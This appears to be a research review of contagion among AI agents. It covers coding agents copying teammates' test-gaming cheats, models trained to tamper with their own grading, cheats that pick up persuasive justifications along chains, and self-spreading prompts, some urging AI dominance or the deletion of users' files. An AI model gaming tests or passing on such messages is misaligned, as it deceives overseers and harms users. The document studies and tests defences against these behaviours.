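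In a further experiment, the accepted cheat stayed in the record, with an added note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Agents copied the cheat less, although the method was as easy to copy as before. This supports the permission explanation, but the penalty may have made some agents more cautious without changing their view of what was allowed.

A third possibility is that the agent treats an accepted label as evidence of what the check rewards. If it wants its work accepted, it then has a reason to cheat, even if it still regards cheating as forbidden. The labels don't separate this possibility from permission.

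Vaid looked for permission inside a model by using a difference-of-means probe on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Such a probe averages the model's internal activity over each of two contrasting sets of examples, then subtracts the second average from the first. The result is a direction, and the further a new case lies along it, the more it resembles the first set. Vaid built the probe from different problems than those used to measure cheating, so the probe could not simply be detecting the problems it was built from. But Llama gave a single reply to each task instead of working with tools over several steps, so its activity is weak evidence about the larger models that produced most of the results. Outside researchers cannot read those models' internal activity.

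### The next problem

To find out whether the effect lasts, Vaid gave agents two problems in a row. The first came with either an accepted cheat or an empty record, and the second always came with an empty record. When both problems were in one conversation, 70% of the agents who had seen the cheat cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of the others. The acceptance sentence alone produces a rate of about 32%, so the earlier exposure accounts for the other 38 points.

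By the second problem, the agent's context contained the teammate's cheat and usually one of its own. The agent might cheat again because it had already done so. Suppose that 94% of exposed agents and 33% of unexposed agents cheated on the first problem, as in the other experiments. If 74% of agents who had cheated did so again, and 11% of those who had been honest now cheated, the rates on the second problem would be 70% and 32%. These match the observed rates, so the teammate's example may have affected the second problem only indirectly, by making the agent more likely to cheat on the first.

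In another experiment, a new agent took over for the second problem and saw only the first agent's notes. The new agent cheated in 39% of cases if the first agent had seen a cheat and 32% if not. With 168 agents per condition, this difference is about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. Most of the effect disappeared without the original conversation, as one would expect if exposure changes an agent's context but not its weights.

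People show similar persistence. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) asked online participants to move a circle across a screen and told them that the rule was to wait at a red light. Waiting cost them about half their possible earnings, and jumping the light harmed nobody. Even so, 58% to 70% waited in the main version of the task. Participants who saw others break the rule broke it more often themselves, and continued to do so later when they were alone. The researchers describe this contagion as moderate, whereas AI agents nearly always copied accepted cheats.

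### Warnings from honest agents

An honest agent could warn its teammates with a note in the record or a message in the team chat. In one experiment a note did not reduce cheating, and in the next a chat message did. But the record labelled the cheat as accepted in the first experiment and had no labels in the second, so the difference in cheating could not be attributed to the type of warning alone. Vaid then tested both types with and without the accepted label. Warnings reduced cheating when the label was absent and largely failed when it was present.

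Vaid concludes that a warning should reach the team before the system accepts the work. This advice is sensible, but the experiment varied whether the record had a label, not when the warning arrived. An agent that reads the warning first might still be persuaded by a label it sees later. An experiment that presented the warning and the label in both orders would show whether timing matters.

The agents also need some way to act on a warning. In *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, Constantin (2026) describes research agents at Google DeepMind that reported each other's cheating. According to Vaid, they had no tools to stop the spread. In Vaid's experiments, the line reversing an acceptance reduced copying, so letting honest agents reverse acceptances might help.

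Some models may need no warning. With a teammate's cheat in the record, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A model that cheats 3.5% of the time would get through 84 cases without cheating about one time in 20, so Opus 5.5's true rate is probably below 3.5%. This is much stronger evidence of resistance than GPT-4o mini's failure to panic in the simulated crowds, because Opus 5.5 could see the cheat, while no other agent in the crowds displayed panic. Opus 5.5 was the only Anthropic model in the experiments, so its resistance could come from how Anthropic trains its models or from something particular to this one. The first 14 experiments used only one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which supplied 80% of all the agents.

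### Networks of 256 agents

In the largest experiment, Vaid planted one cheater in each of several networks with 256 positions and ran them for four rounds. Some networks were grids in which each agent had six neighbours, and others had random connections. Honest agents either stayed silent or posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

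Random placement of the cheater explains only a small part of this contrast. The published counts imply 12 networks with about 191 live agents each, and planted agents presumably filled most of the other positions. In a grid, at most six live agents, or 3%, could sit next to the planted cheater, but 11% of agents cheated in the first round after it appeared. So at least 8% of agents must have started cheating without its example, and each became a new source of exposure whose position nobody had chosen. Most of the cheating neighbours in the 44% figure were probably agents like these, or agents who had copied them.

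The comparison is still better than the one between friends in Framingham. All live agents ran on the same model, had the same task and did not choose their neighbours, so hidden traits can't explain why cheaters clustered together. But cheating neighbours became more common in later rounds, and agents might also have become more willing to cheat over time for other reasons, such as seeing honest submissions fail. Comparing exposed and unexposed agents within each round would deal with this. An agent can also cause its own exposure. If B cheats, its neighbours copy it and B cheats again, B counts as a cheater with cheating neighbours, even though B influenced them.

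The cleanest comparison would be between the planted cheater's neighbours and agents elsewhere in the same network, using only the first round after the cheater appeared. That would leave few exposed agents to study. Each cheater had six neighbours, and eight networks worked on one programming problem and four on another, so there would be at most 48 exposed agents on the first problem and 24 on the second.

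On the second problem, no live agent cheated. About three quarters of the positions held live agents, so about 18 live agents would have been next to a planted cheater. If each had a 44% chance of copying the cheater, the chance of no cheating would be about 1 in 34,000. Something about the problem must have prevented the spread. Perhaps the correct solution was easier to find, or the cheat was harder to write. The evidence for contagion in large networks therefore comes from a single programming problem.

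Vaid does not say whether the 2% figure includes agents working on the second problem. If so, the figure understates how often unexposed agents cheated on the first. About 3,050 of the 9,167 observations came from the second problem, counting each agent once per round. Even if only 1,500 observations on the first problem came from unexposed agents, their cheating rate would be no more than about 6%. Pooling the two problems therefore cannot explain much of the difference between 2% and 44%.

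Every network had a planted cheater, so the experiment did not measure how much cheating would have developed without one. Vaid ran a separate experiment in which agents in teams of 7 or 256 had either an empty record or one showing six honest teammates whose code had failed. This can test whether team size or other agents' failures encourage cheating, but it had no rounds through which a cheat could spread.

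### News of a colleague who broke the rule

Agents may also respond to reports about someone they never see. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked twelve models to recommend a supplier of printer toner. An environmental regulation covered the purchase, but the suppliers certified under it cost nearly twice as much as the others. Some requests ended with a remark that another of the company's offices had either bought from a certified supplier and passed an audit, bought from an uncertified one and been fined, or bought from an uncertified one and not been audited.

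The table averages the published results over the twelve models. It shows how often they recommended a certified supplier, first when the prompt mentioned no fine and then when it described a small fine that was unlikely to be imposed.

| Remark about the other office | No fine mentioned | Small, unlikely fine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 45% |
| Complied and passed an audit | 91% | 71% |
| Broke the rule and paid a fine | 92% | 80% |
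| Broke the rule and escaped an audit | 52% | 30% |

In the last two rows, the other office did the same thing, but the models reacted in opposite ways depending on what happened to that office. Vaid's labels and audit line had a similar effect. The same cheat spread less when the record showed that it had failed or brought a penalty. In both cases, agents responded to the consequences of the conduct as well as the conduct itself.

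Okamoto and colleagues note that the drop in compliance after an office escaped an audit was statistically significant in only two models. Each model had 25 trials per condition, too few to detect a moderate effect. Compliance fell in ten of the twelve models, both with and without the fine, so the effect probably extends beyond those two.

Each remark combines what the office did with information about how the rule is enforced, so the remarks don't isolate the influence of a peer. The remark about escaping an audit also mentions that the office saved about $2,400. The remark about the fine gives the amount, even when the rest of the prompt doesn't mention a fine. A remark saying only that an office had used an uncertified supplier would come closer to isolating the effect of the office's conduct.

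Urgency had a stronger influence on the models than this. When the user said that the toner had to arrive quickly, compliance under the small fine fell to 9% or less in every model. A deadline that affects a whole company could therefore lead many purchasing agents to break the rule at once, even with no contact between them.

### Littering and descriptive norms

Both lines of work draw on psychological research into norms. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguished descriptive norms (what most people do) from injunctive norms (what people approve of). A descriptive norm influences people partly because it is evidence of what works: "If everyone is doing it, it must be a sensible thing to do." An accepted label may influence a coding agent in a similar way.

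Cialdini and colleagues left handbills on the windscreens of cars in a hospital car park. When the floor was covered in litter, 41% of drivers dropped the handbill, compared with 11% when it was clean. A second experiment, in an amusement park, varied the number of handbills on a path. About 40% of people littered when there were eight or sixteen. When there was one, 10% littered, compared with 18% when there were none, a difference that could be chance. The researchers had predicted a fall because they thought one piece of litter draws attention to how clean everything else is. But a later replication described in FORRT's *Social Norms* found that even one piece can lead people to litter.

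A single accepted cheat was enough to persuade almost every agent in Vaid's small teams to cheat. An accepted label shows that cheating worked, whereas a handbill on the ground doesn't show that littering benefited anyone. The two cases also differ in how much honest conduct is visible at the same time. In the large networks, an agent usually had several other neighbours, many of them honest, and exposure to a cheater led to cheating in 44% of cases, compared with 94% in the small teams. That fits the idea that agents respond to what most others do, although the networks differed from the small teams in other ways too.

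Seeing signs that others have broken one rule can also encourage people to break a different one. For *The Spreading of Disorder*, Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008) attached fliers to parked bicycles. According to the Los Angeles Times (2008), 33% of people littered beside a clean wall and 69% beside one with graffiti. Vaid's two-problem experiments tested only whether agents would repeat the same kind of cheating, which is a less demanding test. The effect in people was smaller when Volker (2017) repeated and extended the research with 12,528 people in 33 neighbourhoods.

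## Chains of agents and self-spreading ideas

Vaid showed that agents copy a cheat when they can see it in a teammate's work. A transmission chain can test whether the cheating continues after the agent that introduced it has gone. The second agent sees the first agent's work before producing its own, and the third sees only the second agent's work. If the third agent cheats, it did not copy the first one directly.

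### What a chain can show

Psychologists have passed stories and other material along chains of people since the 1930s to find out what survives. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes models of this process, which predict that a chain drifts away from the original evidence and towards what its members already expect. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) found that language models drift too. As agents passed texts along a chain, biases pulled features such as tone and length towards particular values. A bias too small to notice in one rewriting can become obvious after many.

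This drift makes contagion harder to identify, because agents late in a chain may behave alike whatever the first agent did. Suppose each agent cheats with probability a if the agent before it cheated, and with probability b if it did not. The share of agents who cheat then approaches

b / (1 − a + b),

and after t steps the difference between chains with a cheating first agent and chains with an honest one is only (a − b)ᵗ. If a is 0.7 and b is 0.1, the long-run share is 25%. Six steps after a cheater, 28.5% of agents cheat, compared with 23.8% six steps after an honest agent. The first agent is responsible for only the 4.7 points between them. An experimenter therefore needs matching chains with an honest start, unless agents never cheat without an example. In that case b is zero, and every cheat traces back to the source.

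### Agents that learned to cheat in training

Hu and colleagues first trained four small open models to cheat. Training began with about 47,000 synthetic documents describing weaknesses in a common testing program, followed by ordinary instruction training. The models then attempted hard programming problems and were rewarded whenever their code passed the tests. The testing program loaded files that the models had written, so a submission could interfere with its own grading. All four models learned to do this, although the documents had described it as misaligned.

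Two of these models became the source agents. The one built on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mainly changed how test results were reported, and the one built on Gemma-3-12B mainly stopped the test run before it had checked anything. The researchers counted a submission as a cheat only if it contained a known trick, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter check that did not use the testing program. They inspected 400 such submissions by hand and agreed that every one was a cheat.

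The target agents ran on 14 models that had not had this training. Each target saw three, five or ten of a source's passing submissions, all for other problems, before writing its own code. Its instructions described the examples as solutions from the team's library that had passed the automated tests.

In two further set-ups, the cheat could spread only by a different route. In one, the source and target solved the same problems over 12 rounds and recorded their code and test results in a shared memory. In the other, the source wrote a plan in ordinary English for the target to carry out. The table shows how often various targets cheated when the Qwen model was the source.

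| Target | Ten code examples | Shared memory | Plan, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 29% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 14% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41% | 16% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 11% | under 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | under 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | under 1% | 0% | not tested |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0% | 16% |

The controls make it unlikely that the targets would have cheated anyway. When an untrained copy of the Qwen model wrote the plans, no target cheated on more than 1% of problems, even with up to 16 attempts at each. Code from models that had received only the documents or only the practice led to cheating in at most about 2% of submissions.

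The ranking of the models depends on whether the cheat is passed on through code or through a plan. Llama-3.3-70B never copied the Qwen source's cheat from code but followed plans to cheat on 16% of problems, while Claude Opus 4.7 showed nearly the opposite pattern. A model that rarely copies from code may be unable to work out how to reuse the trick, which a plan explains. But following a plan is weaker evidence that a coder has picked up a habit than copying from code, because the coder is carrying out instructions.

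Some targets may not have recognised the cheat as cheating. The Qwen model put its trick in a separate file that looked like ordinary test set-up, which a programmer might reuse without much thought. The Gemma model's cheat was more obvious, and its submissions often made no attempt at a solution. Claude Opus 4.7 copied this cheat in only 19% of submissions after ten examples.

### Cheating after a failed test

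GPT-5.5, which looks almost immune in the table, was more susceptible in another experiment that allowed retries. A target whose code failed received the error report and revised its work for up to eight rounds. With the Qwen source, GPT-5.5 eventually cheated in 15% of these cases after three examples and 25% after ten.

These rates include only problems on which the target's first attempt failed, so they aren't directly comparable with the rates for first attempts. The chance of cheating also accumulates over repeated attempts, and 4% on each would be enough to produce the 25% rate. Even 4% is about ten times GPT-5.5's rate at first exposure. Failure itself may have encouraged the cheating, but the researchers report no equivalent run with only honest examples to test this.

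Leaving out successful first attempts can also make a susceptible model look resistant. After ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7's cheating rate was 85% on first attempts but only 18% during feedback. When it cheated on the first attempt, it usually passed, so those problems never reached the feedback stage.

### Better excuses along the chain

Hu and colleagues tested whether cheating could outlast its source by building chains of six targets running on the same model. Only the first target received the source's code. Each later target received passing submissions from the one before it, whether honest or not.

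On the full set of problems, honest solutions generally replaced the cheats. The researchers then restricted each chain to problems that its model solved in at most half of its attempts when shown no bad examples. On these problems, cheating persisted in several chains. In Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains, the Gemma model's cheat became more common after the source had left.

Later agents also changed the cheat by placing it inside otherwise normal code and adding comments explaining why it was needed. The number of these justifications rose along the chain, as did a language model's ratings of how convincing an engineer would find them. Code from the sixth agent was much more effective at inducing cheating in new targets than the Gemma model's original code. With ten examples, cheating rose from 16% to 87% for Qwen3-235B and from 19% to 44% for Claude Opus 4.7, while GPT-5.5 stayed below 2%.

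The comments may not account for the whole increase, because the code around the cheat had improved too. A fairer test would remove the comments from the sixth agent's submissions and leave everything else unchanged.

### When a small share of cheats grows

Hu and colleagues also worked out when a few cheats among many honest solutions should multiply. Let x be the share of cheats among one agent's passing submissions. The next agent sees k of these submissions, drawn at random. If x is small, the chance that one of them is a cheat is about kx, and the chance of two or more is small enough to ignore.

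Let θ be the probability that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheat, and u the probability that it passes the tests when it has seen none. About kxθ of its attempts are then cheats, and about u are other passing solutions. Only passing work goes on to the next agent, so the new share of cheats is about

kθx / u = Rx, where R = kθ / u.

A small share of cheats grows at each step if the propagation factor, R, is above 1, and shrinks if R is below 1. R plays the same role as R₀ in the epidemic models of panic.

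Suppose agents see five examples and have an 8% chance of cheating when one of the five is a cheat. If they normally solve half their problems, R is 5 × 0.08 / 0.5, or 0.8, and a 1% share of cheats falls to about 0.5% after three steps. If they solve only a quarter, R is 1.6 and the share rises to about 4%. In the second case the agents are equally willing to cheat, but they produce fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats. This may be why cheating lasted longer on hard problems.

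The researchers tested the role of dilution directly in Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains, by supplying some solutions that had passed the stricter check. If these make up a share s of all candidate submissions, R falls to 1 when

s = (kθ − u) / (1 + kθ − u).

In the example with an R of 1.6, this share is 13%. For the real chains, the formula gave 53%. Cheating grew when the researchers supplied no extra solutions, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. Each condition had only three chains, but the result is good evidence for the model because the researchers chose the share themselves.

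Several of the formula's assumptions can fail. One is that agents never cheat without an example. That was true of the Gemini models in the runs used to estimate R, but a third of the agents in Vaid's teams cheated when they had no example to copy. Cheating in those teams would not die out, however small R was.

The formula also treats θ and u as fixed, but better justifications can raise θ along the chain. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, Hu and colleagues estimated that R was below 1 for cheats without justifications and 3.4 for cheats with them (95% interval 1.4 to 6.3). An engineer who measured R only at the start would have predicted that the cheating would die out.

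Even a correct value of R describes only what happens when cheats are rare. In the example with an R of 0.8, suppose an agent that sees five cheats and no honest code cheats 80% of the time and passes honestly 10% of the time. If a chain starts with nothing but cheats, cheats make up 89% of the passing work at the next step. Cheating could therefore last in a team that begins with a lot of it, although a single cheat would disappear.

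Agents may not see a random sample of each other's work either. In a separate experiment, several models acting as managers assigned more problems to a cheating agent than to an honest version of it. The managers could see how often each agent had passed the tests, and cheating improves that record. If teammates share their code, this selection exposes the others to more cheating.

Chance also matters when agents make few attempts. If an agent makes 20 attempts and has a 5% chance of cheating on each, there is a 36% chance that it never cheats. The spread can then end even if R is above 1.

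### Checking work before passing it on

A reviewer between one agent and the next changes the propagation factor. If it accepts cheats with probability h and other passing work with probability g, R becomes

R × h / g.

Rejecting half of everything would therefore make no difference. But the reviewer does not have to be very accurate. If R is 1.6, a reviewer that accepts half of the cheats and 90% of other work lowers R to 0.89. If R is 3.4, the reviewer would have to accept cheats less than 30% as often as other work to bring R below 1.

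Hu and colleagues tested reviewers in the experiments with plans, but not in the chains, so the formula remains untested. Their reviewers blocked most cheats. Telling a reviewer that the code had passed its tests usually made it accept more cheats. Even the strictest reviewers rejected some correct solutions. When coders reviewed their own work, every model cheated less, but most still cheated sometimes.

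The formula also assumes that h stays constant along the chain. A comment that persuades the next coder might persuade the reviewer as well, and review would then become less effective as the justifications improved. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found that agents verified one another's claims only where the system forced them to. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar found that unchecked factual errors became harder to detect as they passed from raw figures into calculations and then prose.

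### Ideas that ask agents to pass them on

The cheats in Hu and colleagues' chains spread without anyone asking the agents to pass them on. *Mind Viruses* is about ideas that include a request to pass them on. The researchers created these ideas by having a language model write prompts, testing how well each one spread, and repeatedly revising the best. Their results therefore show how far an idea can spread when it has been optimized to do so, but are weak evidence of how ordinary opinions spread.

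The first experiments used teams of six coding agents. The researchers gave the seed agent an idea and instructed it to spread the idea through private messages. Before the session ended, the other agents learned that their context was about to disappear and had a last chance to write down what mattered to them. A language model then scored each agent's memory file from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted an agent as infected only if its file scored 3, which required clear advocacy of the idea.

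Concern for the welfare of whales and of AI systems spread widely. The claim that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. All the ideas spread less when the seed agent could reach only one teammate, which then had to persuade the rest.

Coding agents have no reason to start a whale conservation project, so contagion is the obvious explanation when several of them do. Contagion is harder to infer when agents take up AI welfare, because language models sometimes bring up their own consciousness without encouragement. The style of the messages is not reliable evidence of contagion either. Many successful prompts used words like "resonance", "nodes" and "continuity", but so did newly written prompts that had never gone through selection. Models seem to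 associate this vocabulary with spreading ideas, so two agents could both use it without influencing each other.

### Surviving a memory wipe

To test spread over longer chains, the researchers paired an infected agent with a new one for a short conversation, then erased both agents' contexts and kept only their files. These included an ordinary memory file and a file of standing instructions that the software inserted into the agent's prompt at the start of every session. An agent now counted as infected if its files reflected the idea and would probably lead it to spread the idea again. The researchers then paired infected agents with new partners and repeated the process for up to ten steps.

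Some ideas kept spreading while their content changed. A message about AI rights became a general promise that minds should remember one another, and a message about American dominance became a note about the computer systems that agents run on. Checking only whether agents passed something on would have missed these changes. The ideas that survived best included an instruction for each agent to copy the text word for word.

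The researchers also tested messages that asked agents to take an action, ranging from leaving an advertisement in a file to deleting a user's files. Agents that saved such a message in their standing instructions infected their next partner 55% of the time. Agents that saved it elsewhere infected their next partner 17% of the time, mostly because they never mentioned it in the next session. At these rates, each infected agent would need to contact about two new agents for infections to keep growing if the message was saved in standing instructions, and about six if it was saved elsewhere. The agents chose where to save the message, so some of this difference may reflect how strongly they had accepted it.

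Harmful goals can last longer than these chains. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes goals that persisted through 100 unrelated sessions. Attackers can also exploit trust between agents. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) reports that two Claude models rejected a false claim from a peer but accepted it from a sub-agent.

### What stopped the spread

Agents were easier to infect when they had no task and their standing instructions were blank. Having a task reduced the spread mainly by distracting infected agents from passing the message on. Telling agents that they were on a social network made them more suspicious of messages.

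The most effective protection was a short warning in the standing instructions that other agents might be carrying self-spreading ideas, with an instruction to refuse any request to do something and pass it on. This stopped the action messages completely. Some warned agents also persuaded infected partners to remove the message from their files.

The researchers then tried to defeat the warning by running their search for 15 generations against agents that had it. They tested more than 150 new messages, and none spread beyond one step. This is a much stronger test than showing that the warning stops messages written before it existed. However, all the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the search favoured messages with explicit requests to pass them on, which the warning describes.

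### A preference hidden in a number

Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, studied how a preference can spread without being mentioned. Language models can associate a number with an unrelated idea. When the researchers told a small Qwen model to love the number 613, it became more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. They tested every three-digit number and, for each of ten animals, picked the ten numbers that made the model most likely to name that animal.

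They then told the first of six agents to love one of these numbers and spread that love along the chain. Afterwards they asked each agent for its favourite animal, and discarded the few conversations that had mentioned the target animal. As a control, they repeated the experiment with ten random numbers, because talking about any number could change the answers considerably.

For lions, the rate with the chosen numbers was 20 times the rate with random numbers in the first agent, 6 times in the second and about 2 times in the last. Averaged over the ten animals, the ratio fell from 3.9 in the second agent to 1.4 in the last, where the difference was statistically significant for only three animals. The bias persisted to the end of the chain, but by then it was small in most cases. Weckbecker and colleagues also report larger ratios, up to 7.2 in the last agent, but these exaggerate the typical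 effect because they compare the best of ten chosen numbers with the average of ten random ones.

The effect on truthfulness was smaller still. In a chain of three agents, the researchers compared numbers that made the model more accurate on questions about common misconceptions with numbers that made it less accurate. Accuracy differed by 1.0 percentage point in the first agent and 0.4 in the third. The conversation itself had a larger effect than the choice of numbers, since the third agent scored about 74% with either kind of number, compared with 79% for the model without a conversation.

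### Imitation, persuasion and hidden cues

A model that resists one kind of spread may be susceptible to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro copied the Qwen source's cheat in about three quarters of its submissions, but strongly resisted messages containing a request to pass them on, even when their content was otherwise harmless. A request to copy a message and send it to others is easy to recognise as suspicious. A cheat in a library of approved code comes with no such request, and programmers routinely copy from libraries.

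For the same reason, the short warning would probably not prevent agents from imitating a cheat. A warning about the cheat itself might help, but in Vaid's experiments such warnings largely failed once the system had accepted the cheat. The effect of diluting cheats with honest solutions suggests that good examples would work better.

Hidden cues are the hardest to detect, because the messages never mention the preference they spread. But the cues depend on an association inside the model, and a number linked to lions in one model may not be in another. A chain of different models might therefore pass on the number without the preference. Imitation is less limited by differences between models, since cheats passed from small open models to much larger commercial ones.

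These mechanisms can also combine. In Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains, later agents at first received cheats as code alone, but by the end the cheats came with arguments for them. Weckbecker and colleagues' agents openly encouraged one another to love a number, so the hidden preference spread along with an explicit request to pass something on. The short warning might stop that request, and the preference with it, but neither study tested this.

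## Copying and shared bias in large groups

Influence in a transmission chain runs one way, but agents in a larger population can influence each other repeatedly, and the whole population often ends up agreeing. Copying could explain this agreement, but so could a bias in the model they all run on. To distinguish the two, researchers need to know what the agents choose before they interact.

### The naming game

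The naming game is a standard way to study how a group settles on a shared word when nobody is in charge. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 agents play it, all running on the same language model. The program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from a list of ten letters without knowing the other's choice. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent then sees its partner's choice. Each agent's prompt lists the choices and results from its last five games.

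The prompt does not mention a wider population, so an agent has no reason to seek agreement with anyone but its current partner. Populations still settled on a single letter with all four models, and even groups of 200 did so.

Agents must have influenced each other, because separate runs on the same model settled on different letters, and a shared preference alone would have produced the same letter every time. But some letters won more often than others, so the outcome wasn't pure chance. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, populations consistently settled on A. That agreement was mostly shared bias, since most agents chose A in their first game, before they had any partner to copy.

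A version with only two letters, Q and M, shows how a less obvious bias develops. Llama 3.1 70B agents chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 first games, which is consistent with no preference. After a match they nearly always kept their letter, and after a mismatch they nearly always switched. After two mismatches, however, they favoured M. Agents that had played M and then Q returned to M 85% of the time, while those that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time. By the third game, 56% of choices were M, and M went on to win more often than Q.

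The model has this bias from the start, but agents show it only after they have built up certain histories by playing, so a test of one agent with an empty memory would not detect it.

### Solo preferences and group outcomes

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, compared solo preferences with group outcomes for eleven pairs of words, such as "man" and "woman". For every possible memory of up to five games, they recorded how likely a model was to choose each word. There are 1,365 such memories, and the empty one gives the solo preference. They checked that simulations using these stored probabilities closely matched results from live models. The simulations took little enough compute that the researchers could vary population size from 2 to about 10,000.

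In groups of 24, interaction could magnify, create or overturn a preference. Llama agents individually favoured "Mexican" over "American", and their populations settled on "Mexican" even more often. GPT-4o agents had no individual preference between "White" and "African", but their populations favoured "African". Llama agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". The direction also depended on the model. Agents on all four models had nearly the same individual preferences between "her" and "his", but two models' populations settled on "her" and the other two on "his".

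The baseline is how often agents choose a word before they interact. If 98% of populations settle on a word, shared bias is enough to explain the result when agents already chose that word 98% of the time on their own, but not when they chose it only 50% of the time.

A small solo preference is harder to interpret, because a group can magnify it just by following its initial majority. If each of 101 agents has a 55% chance of initially choosing a particular word, that word starts with a majority 84% of the time. Cases where a group creates a new bias or overturns a solo one are therefore better evidence that interaction did more than magnify an existing preference.

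Flint and colleagues count an agent as neutral even if it has a solo preference of up to about 50.7%, so a bias that a group seems to have created could be a tiny preference that the group magnified. The table tests this for GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African". The last column shows how often "African" would win if agents had a 50.7% preference for it and each group followed the majority of its first choices.

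| Agents | Populations that settled on "African" | Expected from a hidden 50.7% preference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 51% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% |
| 100 | 98% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 67% |

A hidden preference of that size is much too weak to explain the results. The agents' responses to their histories must have favoured "African" as they played.

Large populations are more predictable because chance matters less. A few lucky matches can decide the outcome among three agents, but among 1,000 they mostly cancel out, and a slight bias in how agents respond to their histories builds up over many games. The population size at which one word always won ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Large Llama populations often failed to agree when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

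Since these simulations used only one model's stored responses, developers could look for such biases by testing a single agent with many invented histories. The study did not test populations that mix models, so the results may not apply to them. The agents also earned points for matching their partners, which gave them an incentive to copy.

### Following a visible majority

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) removed that incentive. Each of 50 agents supported one of two opinions. The program repeatedly picked an agent, showed it a list of the others' opinions under random names, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent had no memory, even of its own previous opinion. The experiments covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, on topics from gun control to pizza and pasta.

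If N_A of the N agents support opinion A and N_B support opinion B, the size of the majority is

m = (N_A − N_B) / N,

which runs from −1 when everyone supports B to 1 when everyone supports A. The probability that an agent chooses A closely followed

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1},

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The majority force, β, measures how strongly agents follow the others, and h is the model's bias towards A. An agent is equally likely to choose either opinion when m = −h, so a model biased towards A is undecided only when B has a majority.

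Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.1. When the group is evenly divided, an agent chooses A 60% of the time. When 45 of the 50 agents support B, m is −0.8 and an agent chooses A only 6% of the time. Only the opinions on the list differ between the two cases, so the fall of 54 percentage points is a contagion effect. This effect also maintains the majority for B. Since 6% is less than the 10% of agents who already support A, support for A shrinks even though the model is biased towards A. With these values, the group moves towards B if more than about 60% of agents support B at the start.

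A stronger bias prevents this. With h = 0.3, an agent facing the same majority chooses A 12% of the time, slightly more than the current 10%, so support for A slowly grows until it wins. A group can get stuck on the opinion its model disfavours only if β is above 1 and the bias is smaller than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

which is 0.27 when β is 2. By this formula, groups could get stuck on more than 60% of opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. The researchers checked it by starting groups with 95% support for the disfavoured opinion, and it correctly predicted which ones recovered.

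De Marzo and colleagues call this collective misalignment, but the term here means only that a group departs from its model's own preference. If the model prefers tea and the group settles on coffee, that would count. The researchers estimated the bias h from choices made with the list in view, so it doesn't measure what an agent would choose alone. The S-shape persisted across four rewordings of the prompt, all of which kept the list. The prompt contained little except other agents' opinions, and an agent with a task and evidence of its own might conform much less.

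The evidence on group size is mixed. In De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia's *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), agents chose between two arbitrary options, and their tendency to follow the majority, measured by the majority force β, usually weakened as the group grew. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent chooses the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore has about N·e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. This number falls below one only if β is above ½ ln N, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. By this standard, the largest group that could agree was about 30 agents with Llama 3 70B, 80 with GPT-4o and 1,000 with GPT-4 Turbo.

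In the later study, β stayed about the same or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents, while the bias shrank. That study used different models and mostly meaningful opinions, either of which could explain why its results differ from the earlier study's. In both studies, agents in larger groups have a longer list to read, whereas an agent in the naming game sees only its last five games, however large the population.

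### One source or several

In simple contagion, each exposure has its own independent chance of passing something on. If that chance is p, the probability of adoption after k exposures is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each exposure independently has a 20% chance of causing adoption, the total chance is 20%, 36% and 49% after one, two and three exposures, so each one adds less than the last. In threshold contagion, also called complex contagion, the first few sources have little effect and adoption then rises sharply. *Cognitive cascades* (2021) explains that the threshold may be a number or a proportion of neighbours.

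The type of contagion affects which networks help it spread. A connection to a distant part of the network speeds up simple contagion, but *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) points out that such a connection usually delivers only one exposure, which may fall below the threshold. Threshold contagion spreads better in clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours are also connected to each other and several of them can adopt together.

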